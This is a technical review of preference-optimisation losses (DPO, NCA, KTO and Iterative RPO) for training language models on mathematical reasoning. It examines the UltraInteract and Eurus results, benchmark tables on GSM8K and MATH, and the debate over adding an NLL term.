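The starting scores on both tests are also suspiciously low. *Rho-1* (2024), a study of which tokens to use in pretraining, tested Mistral 7B before any fine-tuning, with a few worked examples in the prompt. That model scored 64.7% on SVAMP, 68.5% on ASDiv and 11.6% on a subset of MATH, compared with 65.3%, 74.3% and 11.7% for the NCA model. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the chat model already had most of this ability and failed to show it under the test conditions. NCA may have recovered the ability, or only taught the model to format its answers suitably.

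Supervised fine-tuning on the same data worked much better. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraInteract's correct answers together with general chat data. Without any preference training, their model scored 32.6% on MATH, 82.2% on SVAMP and 84.1% on ASDiv. Its MATH score was nearly three times that of the model trained directly with NCA.

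The 7B model was therefore first trained on UltraInteract during preference training. In that situation, a loss that makes correct answers more probable partly substitutes for SFT, and DPO does this less than NCA. The result is weak evidence of what NCA adds to a model that has already learned from the correct answers. The 8x7B model is a fairer test, and its gains were small.

### Answers from other models

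The theory also assumes that the answers in the dataset come from the reference model, but UltraInteract's did not. According to Yuan and colleagues, the correct answers came from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the wrong ones came from weaker open models.

The same calculation as before shows what the loss then teaches. Let $q_w(y)$ be the probability of an answer among the chosen ones and $q_l(y)$ its probability among the rejected ones. For each answer, the pairwise NCA loss is lowest at

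$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{2\, q_w(y)}{q_w(y) + q_l(y)}.$$

The target depends only on how much more typical an answer is of the chosen set than of the rejected set. If the two sets come from different models, they differ in vocabulary and layout as well as in correctness, and the model can use any of these differences to tell them apart. It could lower the loss considerably by learning to write like GPT-3.5, even if its solutions became no more accurate. Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise choosing noise that resembles the data for this reason.

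DPO faces the same problem, and the conditions were particularly bad for it. The rejected answers came from other models, which favours Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. The 8x7B model had also just had SFT on the same chosen answers, which tends to make their likelihood fall more steeply during DPO. The 6.2-point drop therefore shows what DPO can do after SFT when the model did not generate the pairs. Pairs sampled from the model itself might have led to a different result.

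### Whether the chosen probability explains the result

Chen and colleagues also tracked the probability of the chosen answers during training. It fell with DPO and rose with NCA on both kinds of data. They hypothesize that this is why NCA does better at reasoning, where the chosen answer is often the correct one.

The experiment cannot separate this explanation from some others. NCA's push on the chosen answer is a form of imitation, so another round of SFT on the correct answers, or DPO with an added NLL term, might have done as well. The mathematics test included neither. It also used the same $\beta$ for both losses, although $\beta$ affects only how quickly the push on a pair fades in DPO, while in NCA it also sets how far the chosen answer should rise. A larger $\beta$ would have kept the DPO model closer to its starting point and might have reduced the damage. In the chat experiments,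 which varied $\beta$, DPO collapsed at some settings, while NCA remained stable over a wider range.

UltraFeedback pairs made up about 60% of the training data, and in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, DPO on such pairs alone lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Some of the harm in the UltraInteract test may therefore have come from these general chat pairs rather than the mathematical ones.

### When to prefer DPO

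Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code, where good answers are rare and a model should stay close to the ones in the dataset. They suggest that DPO may be better for general instruction following, such as summarisation or role-play, because the chosen answer there is only the better of two and a model can improve by moving away from both. They also recommend trying NCA whenever DPO training is unstable. They describe this advice as largely empirical.

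One of their sample answers illustrates the difference. The prompt asks for $X$ if $X^2 + 3 = 12$. The chosen answer works through the steps and gives both 3 and −3, and the rejected one refuses to solve the equation. After DPO, the model replied that $X$ should be 3, with no working or negative root. After NCA, it followed the chosen answer's steps. A single example proves little, but this one shows how a model can move away from the rejected answer without getting close to the chosen one.

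The evidence for the other half of the advice is weak. In the chat experiments with two answers per prompt, InfoNCA, which is practically DPO at such a low $\alpha$, beat NCA by 7.38 to 7.32 on MT-Bench and by 90.7% to 89.9% on AlpacaEval. DPO also produced the better 7B model on HumanEval and Big-Bench Hard, so the results don't divide neatly between chat and reasoning. Developers can easily try both methods, since Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used open-source training library, still lists pairwise NCA as an alternative loss for preference data.

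## Eurus: DPO, KTO and noise-contrastive alignment on the same pairs

Chen and colleagues' test did not settle how DPO and NCA compare on a small model that has already learned from UltraInteract's correct answers. Yuan and colleagues, who built the dataset, made that comparison while training the Eurus models, and added a third loss, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). In their April 2024 preprint, they wrote that DPO "hurts" the performance of a fine-tuned Eurus model. They changed this to "sometimes hurts" in the version published at ICLR in 2025. The published version also has results for a second model and a second set of training data, on which DPO did much better.

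### UltraInteract

UltraInteract contains 86,000 problems from 12 existing datasets in mathematics, programming and logic. Yuan and colleagues chose problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve. For preference training, they used only problems with known answers or test cases. About 113,000 of the roughly 220,000 preference pairs are mathematical, and these come mainly from MATH, MathQA and GSM8K.

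Each problem has its own tree of attempts. A model proposes a solution in numbered steps, as text or Python code. An interpreter runs the code, and a checker returns right or wrong. GPT-4, which has the reference answer, then writes a critique. Each turn has one correct and one incorrect attempt, which form a pair. The correct attempt ends its branch, and the next turn continues from the incorrect attempt, its output and the critique. A tree can have up to five turns. In a pair from a later turn, the prompt $x$ is the whole conversation so far.

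One of the mathematical trees starts with (−3 − 2i) − (1 + 4i), which equals −4 − 6i. The first attempt crashes because it writes the imaginary unit as i, while Python uses j. The second runs but returns −2 + 2j, and the critique then gives the correct real and imaginary parts. In the third turn, the chosen solution subtracts the real and imaginary parts separately and gets the right answer. The rejected solution has a sign error in its first line of code, although its last line evaluates to the correct value, −4 − 6j. A pair like this trains a model to use feedback as much as to do arithmetic.

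Many of the chosen solutions are ones a small model would rarely write. If 20 attempts produced no correct solution, Yuan and colleagues tried again with stronger models, up to GPT-4 Turbo. If that failed too, they gave the model the reference solution to work from. For mathematics without code, they hid the numbers in the answer so the model could not just copy it.

SFT used the 287,000 correct answers without the conversations that led to them, plus general chat data. The preference stage used all the pairs with their conversations, plus 340,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback. The models were therefore not trained on UltraInteract's conversations until the preference stage.

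### The KTO loss

DPO needs two answers to the same problem, but KTO needs only a good or bad label on each answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based KTO on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, are less sensitive to changes further from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with gambles, the median person gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain.

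KTO treats the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ of an answer as the outcome. Its reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Measuring this accurately would require sampling from the model, so KTO estimates it roughly from the current batch. It pairs each problem with the answer to a different problem, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative.

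The loss then compares the answer with the reference point:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{KTO}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(z - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - z\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers. Training minimises the average of this loss over all answers and treats $z$ as a constant when computing the gradient. If $\lambda_D$ is 1 and $z$ is 0.1, a good solution with an implicit reward of 0.4 has a loss of $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 0.43.

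The reference point stops the model from lowering the loss on good answers just by making all text in that style more probable. If this raises a good solution's implicit reward by 0.5, the mismatched answers also gain about 0.5, the reference point rises with them, and the loss stays the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the estimate of the reference point quickly approaches zero if the model has already had SFT on the same good answers, which is nearly the case in Eurus.

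DPO and NCA use $-\log\sigma$, which keeps growing as an answer moves in the wrong direction, while KTO uses $\sigma$, which levels off at both ends. If $u = \hat r_\theta - z$, where $z$ is the reference point, KTO's upward push on a good answer is $\lambda_D\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is largest at $u = 0$ and shrinks on either side. The next table compares the upward push on the chosen solution's implicit reward under the three losses, with $z = 0$ and $\lambda_D = 1.33$, the value Yuan and colleagues used for $\lambda_D$.

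| Chosen implicit reward | Rejected implicit reward | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| −4 | −8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

KTO counters a moderate drop in the chosen solution's probability much more strongly than DPO does, but it has almost no effect once that probability has dropped a long way. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because a "good" answer with a very low probability under the model may be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO may ignore answers that are hard to learn but necessary. That risk seems greater in mathematics, where an answer checker makes fewer labelling errors than people do and an improbable correct solution may belong to a hard problem.

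KTO handles each answer separately, so a dataset builder can use all eight solutions to a problem even if seven or all eight are wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights so that the good answers have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good answer for every seven bad ones, $\lambda_D$ would be 7 to 10.5 times $\lambda_U$. Eurus did not use KTO's ability to learn from unpaired answers, because KTO received the same pairs as the other two losses.

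Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO helped with mathematics even though the training data was general chat. They trained an SFT version of Zephyr, the chat model in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, on UltraFeedback. Accuracy on GSM8K was 39.0% after SFT, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. Replacing $\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$ in the KTO loss lowered the score to 42.5%, so the levelling-off seems to matter a great deal. DPO did no harm here, but Xiao and colleagues measured a six-point drop on GSM8K after DPO on the same dataset.

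### The Eurus results

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to make Eurus-7B, and made a second model from Llama 3 8B. They trained each for one pass with DPO, KTO and NCA, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 and the learning rate at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. On the mathematics tests, each model answered both in plain text and with code, and the table shows the better of the two scores. The multi-turn test measures how many problems the model solves within five turns, with feedback along the way. The last column averages all 12 tests, which also cover programming, general reasoning and following instructions.

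| Model | MATH | GSM-Plus | TheoremQA | SVAMP | ASDiv | Multi-turn mathematics | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, SFT | 32.6 | 52.1 | 20.0 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 28.4 | 46.5 |
| with DPO | 28.3 | 51.0 | 20.9 | 78.7 | 83.8 | 32.4 | 44.5 |
| with KTO | 33.2 | 55.0 | 20.6 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| with NCA | 34.2 | 54.9 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 38.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 32.0 | 50.7 | 21.3 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 24.5 | 46.6 |
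| with DPO | 26.8 | 45.3 | 21.4 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 39.2 | 42.4 |
| with KTO | 34.2 | 54.8 | 24.9 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| with NCA | 34.8 | 55.2 | 25.4 | 79.9 | 87.5 | 36.3 | 49.6 |

DPO lowered the MATH score by 4.3 points on one model and 5.2 on the other, several times what chance would explain on the usual 5,000 test problems. Averaged over the five single-turn mathematics tests, KTO gained 1.4 points on Eurus-7B and 2.2 on the Llama model, and NCA gained 1.8 and 2.6. Yuan and colleagues write that both methods consistently improved all five scores, but on the Llama model both lowered SVAMP by about 2 points.

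DPO lowered scores most on the simple word problems. On the Llama model, it cut SVAMP from 82.2% to 54.1% and ASDiv from 83.7% to 67.5%. The score on TheoremQA, which has university-level questions, didn't fall on either model. DPO had the same effect on the Mixtral model in Chen and colleagues' test. A loss of mathematical ability would probably affect the harder questions too, so DPO may instead have changed how the models respond to simple questions.

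The multi-turn scores support this reading. DPO raised the Llama model's score from 24.5% to 39.2%, more than either KTO or NCA. Part of the multi-turn gain under all three losses must come from the data, since SFT had left out the conversations.

DPO failed completely at a larger scale. In the preprint, Yuan and colleagues report that the rewards fell without limit when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Eurus model with DPO. KTO raised that model's overall average from 57.1% to 58.4%, and NCA raised it to 59.0%. The published version replaces this model with one based on Mixtral 8x22B and gives results for KTO and NCA but not for DPO.

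### The hypothesis about the chosen reward

To explain DPO's results, Yuan and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards during training. Under all three losses, the rejected answers became less probable and the margin grew. But the average implicit reward of Eurus-7B's chosen answers ended at −1.26 under DPO, 0.16 under NCA and 0.4 under KTO. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a typical chosen answer therefore became about 300,000 times less probable under DPO, 5 times more probable under NCA and 55 times more probable under KTO.

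Yuan and colleagues propose that this matters more in reasoning than in conversation. Many replies can be good in a conversation, so it may be enough for the chosen reply to rank above the rejected one. In reasoning, correct answers are few compared with incorrect ones, so if a correct solution becomes less probable, the lost probability is more likely to go to incorrect ones. They conclude that the reward for the chosen solution should rise in absolute terms, and suggest that its final value may serve as a proxy for performance.

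On Eurus-7B, KTO has the highest final chosen reward and the highest overall average, followed by NCA and then DPO. But with only three methods, an unrelated quantity would match the order of the averages one time in six. The losses also differ in other ways, including how fast the gradient on an answer shrinks, and any of these differences could explain the averages.

On the Llama model, a higher chosen reward did not always go with a higher score. The final chosen rewards were −2.7 for DPO, 0.33 for NCA and 1.07 for KTO, yet NCA had a slightly higher overall average than KTO. On the five single-turn mathematics tests, NCA was ahead of KTO on both models, by 56.0% to 55.6% on Eurus-7B and by 56.6% to 56.1% on the Llama model. These gaps are small, but they don't support the idea that a higher chosen reward is better once it is above zero. The results support only the narrower conclusion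 that NCA and KTO, which raised the chosen reward, did better than DPO, which lowered it.

Other experiments also weaken the hypothesis. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, DPO improved a mathematics model while the chosen solutions became less probable. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that making better answers more probable did not consistently improve models, though it measured win rates rather than mathematical accuracy.

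*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes the problem to the rejected solution instead. DPO never entirely stops penalizing incorrect solutions, and this can damage the reasoning they share with correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues also applied their idea to a separate reward model. To the usual loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores, they added terms that push the chosen answer's score above zero and the rejected one's below it:

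$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l).$$

The added terms raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 77.5% to 87.0%. When the training data was only general chat, the same terms lowered accuracy in every category. This fits the view that absolute values matter more in reasoning. But a reward model's scores don't have to add up to one, so lowering one score doesn't force others up. The experiment therefore cannot test whether probability lost by correct solutions goes to wrong ones.

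### The same losses on other data

For the published version, Yuan and colleagues replaced all the GPT answers in UltraInteract with answers from open models, to test whether proprietary models were necessary. Llama models generated 57% of the answers in the new preference data, and earlier Eurus models generated 28%. The researchers then repeated SFT and preference training on Llama 3 8B, once with the new data and once with the original and new data combined. In a separate run, they kept the original answers but split the trees into single-turn pairs.

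| Preference data | All tests: SFT | DPO | KTO | NCA | Five mathematics tests: SFT | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.6 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 54.0 | 43.0 | 56.1 | 56.6 |
| Original, single-turn pairs | 46.6 | 47.1 | 48.1 | 48.6 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Regenerated | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 58.0 | 53.9 | 59.8 | 57.8 |
| Original and regenerated | 50.6 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 60.1 |

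Over all 12 tests, DPO had trailed SFT by 4.2 points. It trailed by only 0.4 on the regenerated data and led by 0.4 on both versions together. NCA's lead over SFT shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 in both cases. Only KTO kept a clear lead, of 1.9 points on the regenerated data and 1.6 on both versions together.

On the regenerated data alone, DPO still scored 4 points below SFT in mathematics, again mainly because of SVAMP and ASDiv, although its MATH score was almost the same (37.5% against 37.7%). A jump in multi-turn mathematics from 29.7% to 44.0% nearly made up for this in the overall average. With both versions of the data together, all three losses improved on SFT in mathematics, and NCA's advantage over DPO shrank to 1 point, from 13.5 on the original data.

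The regenerated answers may have worked better with DPO because they came from models closer to the one being trained. Ren and Sutherland's theory predicts less damage when the model could have written the rejected answers itself. But the new data also changed the SFT stage, so preference training started from a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues report no reward curves for the retrained models, so it is unclear whether DPO still made the chosen answers less probable.

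The single-turn run is a cleaner comparison because the SFT model and the source of the answers stayed the same. Removing the conversations raised DPO's SVAMP score from 54.1% to 76.9% and cut its average deficit on the five mathematics tests from 11 points to less than 1. Much of the damage in the original comparison therefore came from combining DPO with long conversations that SFT had not prepared the model for. On MATH, however, DPO still scored 27.1%, against 32.0% after SFT. KTO and NCA also fell below SFT on that test, to 30.7% and 30.5%.

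Another run casts doubt on how much the mathematical pairs contributed to KTO's gains. Yuan and colleagues trained the Llama model with KTO on UltraFeedback alone. Its average on the five mathematics tests was 56.3%, compared with 55.9% after training on UltraInteract alone and 56.1% after training on both. General chat data thus produced the whole single-turn gain, much as in Ethayarajh and colleagues' test on GSM8K. UltraInteract mainly helped the model on multi-turn problems.

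### Later comparisons of the three losses

The ranking of the three losses also depends on what the training is for. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) used them to train models that score solutions step by step. They took 33,000 mathematics problems from UltraInteract, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and trained the same model on these solutions. They then scored each step by its implicit reward. They also tried a cross-entropy loss, which raises the implicit reward of every correct solution and lowers that of every incorrect one.

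| Loss | Choosing among sampled solutions | Solving MATH-500 directly |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |

The first column is the average accuracy when the trained model picks one of up to 64 solutions written by other models. DPO was the best at picking solutions and the worst at writing them, while KTO was the reverse. NCA lowered solving accuracy by almost 10 points and cross-entropy lowered it by more than 16, even though the cross-entropy loss directly rewards making correct solutions more probable. A loss that pushes the chosen reward up therefore does not necessarily preserve a model's accuracy. However, the researchers chose $\beta$ (0.05) for these scoring models, and a value chosen for solving problems might have done less harm.

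The choice of settings is also a problem for the original Eurus comparison, because Yuan and colleagues used one learning rate for all three losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, so tuning might have helped KTO more than DPO. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025), the best learning rate for preference training in mathematics varied with the data-generation method, and the best $\beta$ was 0.01, a tenth of the value in Eurus.

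Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ for each of eight losses, not including KTO. Four, including DPO, compare the two answers in a pair, and the other four, including NCA and Cal-DPO, score each answer separately. After SFT on general chat data and preference training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B won 19.0% of comparisons on the chat test ArenaHard with DPO and 15.1% with NCA. On mathematics, with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the losses that compare answers did as well as the others or better.

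Gorbatovski and colleagues propose an explanation that conflicts with the Eurus hypothesis. A loss that scores answers separately keeps adjusting the absolute level of the rewards on pairs the model already ranks correctly. They suggest that this uses up capacity the model needs for harder pairs. On this view, NCA's control over the chosen reward has a drawback, which would matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model.

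## Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization: pairs the model generates itself

Eurus was trained in a single pass on pairs that came mostly from other models. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) instead had the model write both solutions in every pair, trained it on those pairs, and repeated the process with the improved model. They also added an NLL term to the DPO loss. Iterative RPO produced some of the largest gains reported up to that point for DPO in mathematics, but later experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the NLL term caused those gains.

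### The algorithm

Pang and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B Chat and used only the 7,500 or so training problems of GSM8K. Each round has five steps:

1. Sample 30 solutions to every problem from the current model, at a temperature of 0.8 (a higher temperature makes the samples more varied).
2. Compare each final answer with the known one and sort the solutions into right and wrong. Add the dataset's human-written solution to the right ones, so that even a problem the model never solves has a correct solution.
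3. Form 10 pairs per problem by going through the two lists in parallel, starting a list again when it runs out. Drop problems without a wrong solution and pairs that are too long. This leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. Train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss plus the NLL term, using the model from the start of the round as the reference model.
5. Return to step 1 with the trained model, which now generates the samples and also serves as the new reference.

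The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin and $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution. After trying four values of each setting, Pang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

The NLL term adds to the gradient only on the chosen solution. The loss pushes that solution's log-probability up with a force of $\beta\sigma(-m) + \alpha/|y_w|$ and the rejected one's down with $\beta\sigma(-m)$. For a solution of 100 tokens, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and the NLL term 0.01. When the margin reaches 3, DPO's contribution has fallen to 0.005 while the NLL term's is still 0.01, so the chosen solution is pushed up three times as hard as the rejected one is pushed down.

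Even with the NLL term, the chosen solution's probability can fall. In the earlier example, the chosen log-probability dropped from −50 to −60 and the rejected one from −52 to −92. The NLL term rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the total loss still drops from 1.19 to 0.65, whereas NCA's loss would have risen.

### Results and ablations

The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set, with one answer per problem.

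| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on the human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| SFT on twice as many chosen solutions | 66.9 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with NLL term, one round | 73.1 |
| One round with twice as many pairs | 74.8 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 |
| Three rounds | 81.1 |
| Four rounds | 81.6 |

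Two other models based on Llama 2 70B, MetaMath and WizardMath, had reached 82.3% and 81.6% using additional problems. Iterative RPO matched them with only the original training set.

Negative examples account for part of the gain. One round of Iterative RPO scored 7.9 points higher than SFT on the chosen solutions. Both methods train on the same correct solutions, but only Iterative RPO also lowers the probability of wrong ones. Doubling the number of correct solutions used for SFT closed little of the gap. Pang and colleagues found that SFT on the chosen solutions raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar contrast on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Another round of SFT on the model's own correct solutions mainly shortened its answers,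 while DPO on its own pairs also made it more accurate.

The NLL term made an even larger difference, raising the first-round score from 61.8% to 73.1%. Training the model to imitate the chosen solutions through SFT beforehand did not replace the term, since DPO then lowered the score from 65.2% to 60.3%. The chosen solutions gained probability during training with the term but lost it without the term, especially after SFT. Neither imitation nor plain DPO scored above 67%, so most of the first-round gain depended on combining them.

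Repeated sampling added something that more data could not. Two rounds use about twice as many pairs as one, but doubling the pairs within a single round gave only 74.8%, against 78.0% for two rounds. That leaves 3.2 points for the second round's other changes. Fresh samples are one of them, but the reference model changes as well. If every round reached the theoretical optimum, the model after $k$ rounds would be

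$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the solution of a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Updating the reference therefore weakens the overall penalty for drifting from the original model, and the ablation cannot separate this from the effect of fresh samples.

On MATH, three rounds raised accuracy from 12.5% to 17.7%, 19.9% and 20.8%. Imitating only the chosen solutions gave 16.8%, which is 0.9 points below the first round of Iterative RPO. That gap is close to the statistical error, so negative examples seem to have mattered much less than on GSM8K. Plain DPO scored 12.4%, or 10.5% after SFT.

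The probabilities explain DPO's failure to improve accuracy on MATH less well than they explain its result on GSM8K, because the probability of the chosen solutions hardly changed on MATH. It also hardly changed on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but plain DPO raised accuracy there from 77.8% to 82.8%, more than imitation did.

### Multi-turn iterative DPO

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) applied iterative DPO to models that use Python to solve problems. As in Eurus, an interpreter runs the model's code and returns the output, here for up to six turns. The text of a solution therefore includes the interpreter's output, which the model did not write.

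Their version of DPO leaves those passages out of the margin. If $M(y)$ is the set of positions in solution $y$ that the model itself wrote, the implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t \in M(y)} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The interpreter returns the same output for the same code, whichever model wrote it, so its output should contribute nothing to the ratio between the two models. Ordinary DPO would include the model's predictions of that output in the ratio and so train the model to predict error reports. The derivation requires what came before to fully determine the interpreter's output. With random replies, such as those of a human user, an extra term that depends on the reply would remain and bias the loss.

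Xiong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 510,000 solutions with code, then ran three rounds of DPO. For each problem, they sampled 30 solutions and kept one pair. Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google, gained 6.4 points on GSM8K, reaching 83.9%, and 5.1 points on MATH, reaching 51.2%. The other three models gained 2 to 5 points on each test. Leaving out the interpreter's messages added 1 to 2.5 points over ordinary iterative DPO. On every model, the method also beat reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which samples solutions and imitates only the correct ones.

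In a further ablation relevant to Pang and colleagues' two rounds, Xiong and colleagues kept the original SFT model as the reference throughout, and Gemma reached only 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. Updating the reference each round thus contributed more to the total gain than everything else in the procedure. Weakening the penalty directly, by setting $\beta$ to 0.01 instead of 0.1 while still updating the reference, did not work as well and gave scores of 81.7% and 50.1%.

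### Why the gains shrink

The four rounds of Iterative RPO on GSM8K added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The last gain is smaller than the statistical error of the test. Pang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the fixed set of problems.

As the model improves, it gets more problems right on every attempt, and these drop out because there is no wrong solution to pair with a correct one. With 30 attempts, the chance of getting a pair is 79% for a problem the model solves 95% of the time, but only 26% for one it solves 99% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.3 for the last two rounds to get enough errors. That kept up the number of pairs, but mistakes that a model makes only at a high temperature are probably less useful for correcting the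 ones it makes under test conditions.

The samples also become more alike. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, variety fell quickly as the share of correct solutions from Gemma rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. The third round did not improve the MATH score when all the samples came from the current model. Taking a third of them from the previous round's model restored the improvement and raised the final score from 49.5% to 51.2%. The loss of variety also explains why the weak penalty fell behind. A $\beta$ of 0.01 gave the best model after one round, but that model then produced worse data for the next round.

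New problems may also help. Xiong and colleagues used a different third of their 60,000 problems in each round, and the third round improved both scores more than the second. But most of these problems were reworded or extended versions of GSM8K and MATH training problems, so they added less new material than 60,000 original problems would have.

A model cannot learn from correct solutions to hard problems if it never generates any. After Xiong and colleagues' training, Gemma solved more problems in one attempt, but its pass@k for $k$ above 16 was about the same as before. Preference training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve given enough attempts.

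More sampling can find additional correct solutions, but with diminishing returns. Raising the number of samples per problem from 6 to 12 increased the share of problems with a usable pair from 60% to 83%, and accuracy on MATH rose by 2 points. With 30 samples, 92.5% of problems had a usable pair, but accuracy on MATH did not improve further.

One reason may be that solutions found only after many attempts often have faulty reasoning. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experts check solutions that an answer checker had passed. When two attempts were enough to get both a right and a wrong answer, 28% of the passed solutions had faulty reasoning. The share was 35% when it took three or four attempts, and 49% when it took five to eight. If a checker passes 2% of bad solutions, almost every passed solution is sound when the model reasons correctly half the time, but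 about two thirds are faulty when it does so only 1% of the time.

Rao and colleagues then ran iterative DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different numbers of samples. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.9% to 21.7% with two samples per problem, but only to 20.7% with 16, although 16 samples gave three times as many pairs. Their method, PACE, samples two solutions. If both fail, it shows the model its failed attempt and the right answer and asks for a corrected version. It keeps the correction only if the model can reach the right answer from the corrected reasoning alone. PACE scored 22.2%, half a point more than two samples without correction, so most of its advantage over 16 samples came from sampling less.

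### The dispute over the NLL term

Xiong and colleagues tested the NLL term in their own set-up and got the opposite result from Pang and colleagues. Adding it lowered Gemma's final score from 83.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH. With the term, the model was best after the second round and got worse in the third.

They suspected that the effect of the NLL term depended on the amount of earlier SFT. Pang and colleagues had started from a general chat model, while Gemma had already been trained on half a million worked solutions. So they gave Gemma only 100 steps of SFT, enough for it to learn to use Python, and ran one round of DPO. This time the NLL term helped. The table compares these results with the others.

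| Starting model | Rounds | Test | Without NLL term | With NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1 | GSM8K | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, 100 steps of SFT | 1 | GSM8K | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, full SFT | 3 | GSM8K | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | several | Five tests | 47.0 | 46.2 |

The last row comes from *Online-DPO-R1*, a project in which Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran iterative DPO on the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 0.8-point difference is too small to show that the term is harmful, but it doesn't support using the term either.

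Pang and colleagues argue that the NLL term helps because it keeps the probability of the chosen solutions from falling. Xiong and colleagues argue that it hurts because, once a model has learned the task, more imitation concentrates its probability on fewer solutions, and the next round then has less varied samples to learn from. In the third round, the average log-probability of the chosen solutions was −126 with the NLL term and −166 without it. The model trained without the term was more accurate even though it gave its correct solutions far less probability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this probability should be as high as possible.

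The two Gemma tests also differ in their number of rounds, which weakens the evidence for the underfitting explanation. Any loss of variety builds up over several rounds, and the test in which the NLL term helped had only one. Pang and colleagues also found that the term helped Llama even after SFT on the chosen solutions. One round of preference training then gave a score of 73.1% with the term and 60.3% without it. That SFT was much lighter than Gemma's, but if the term helped only by correcting underfitting, the benefit should at least have shrunk.

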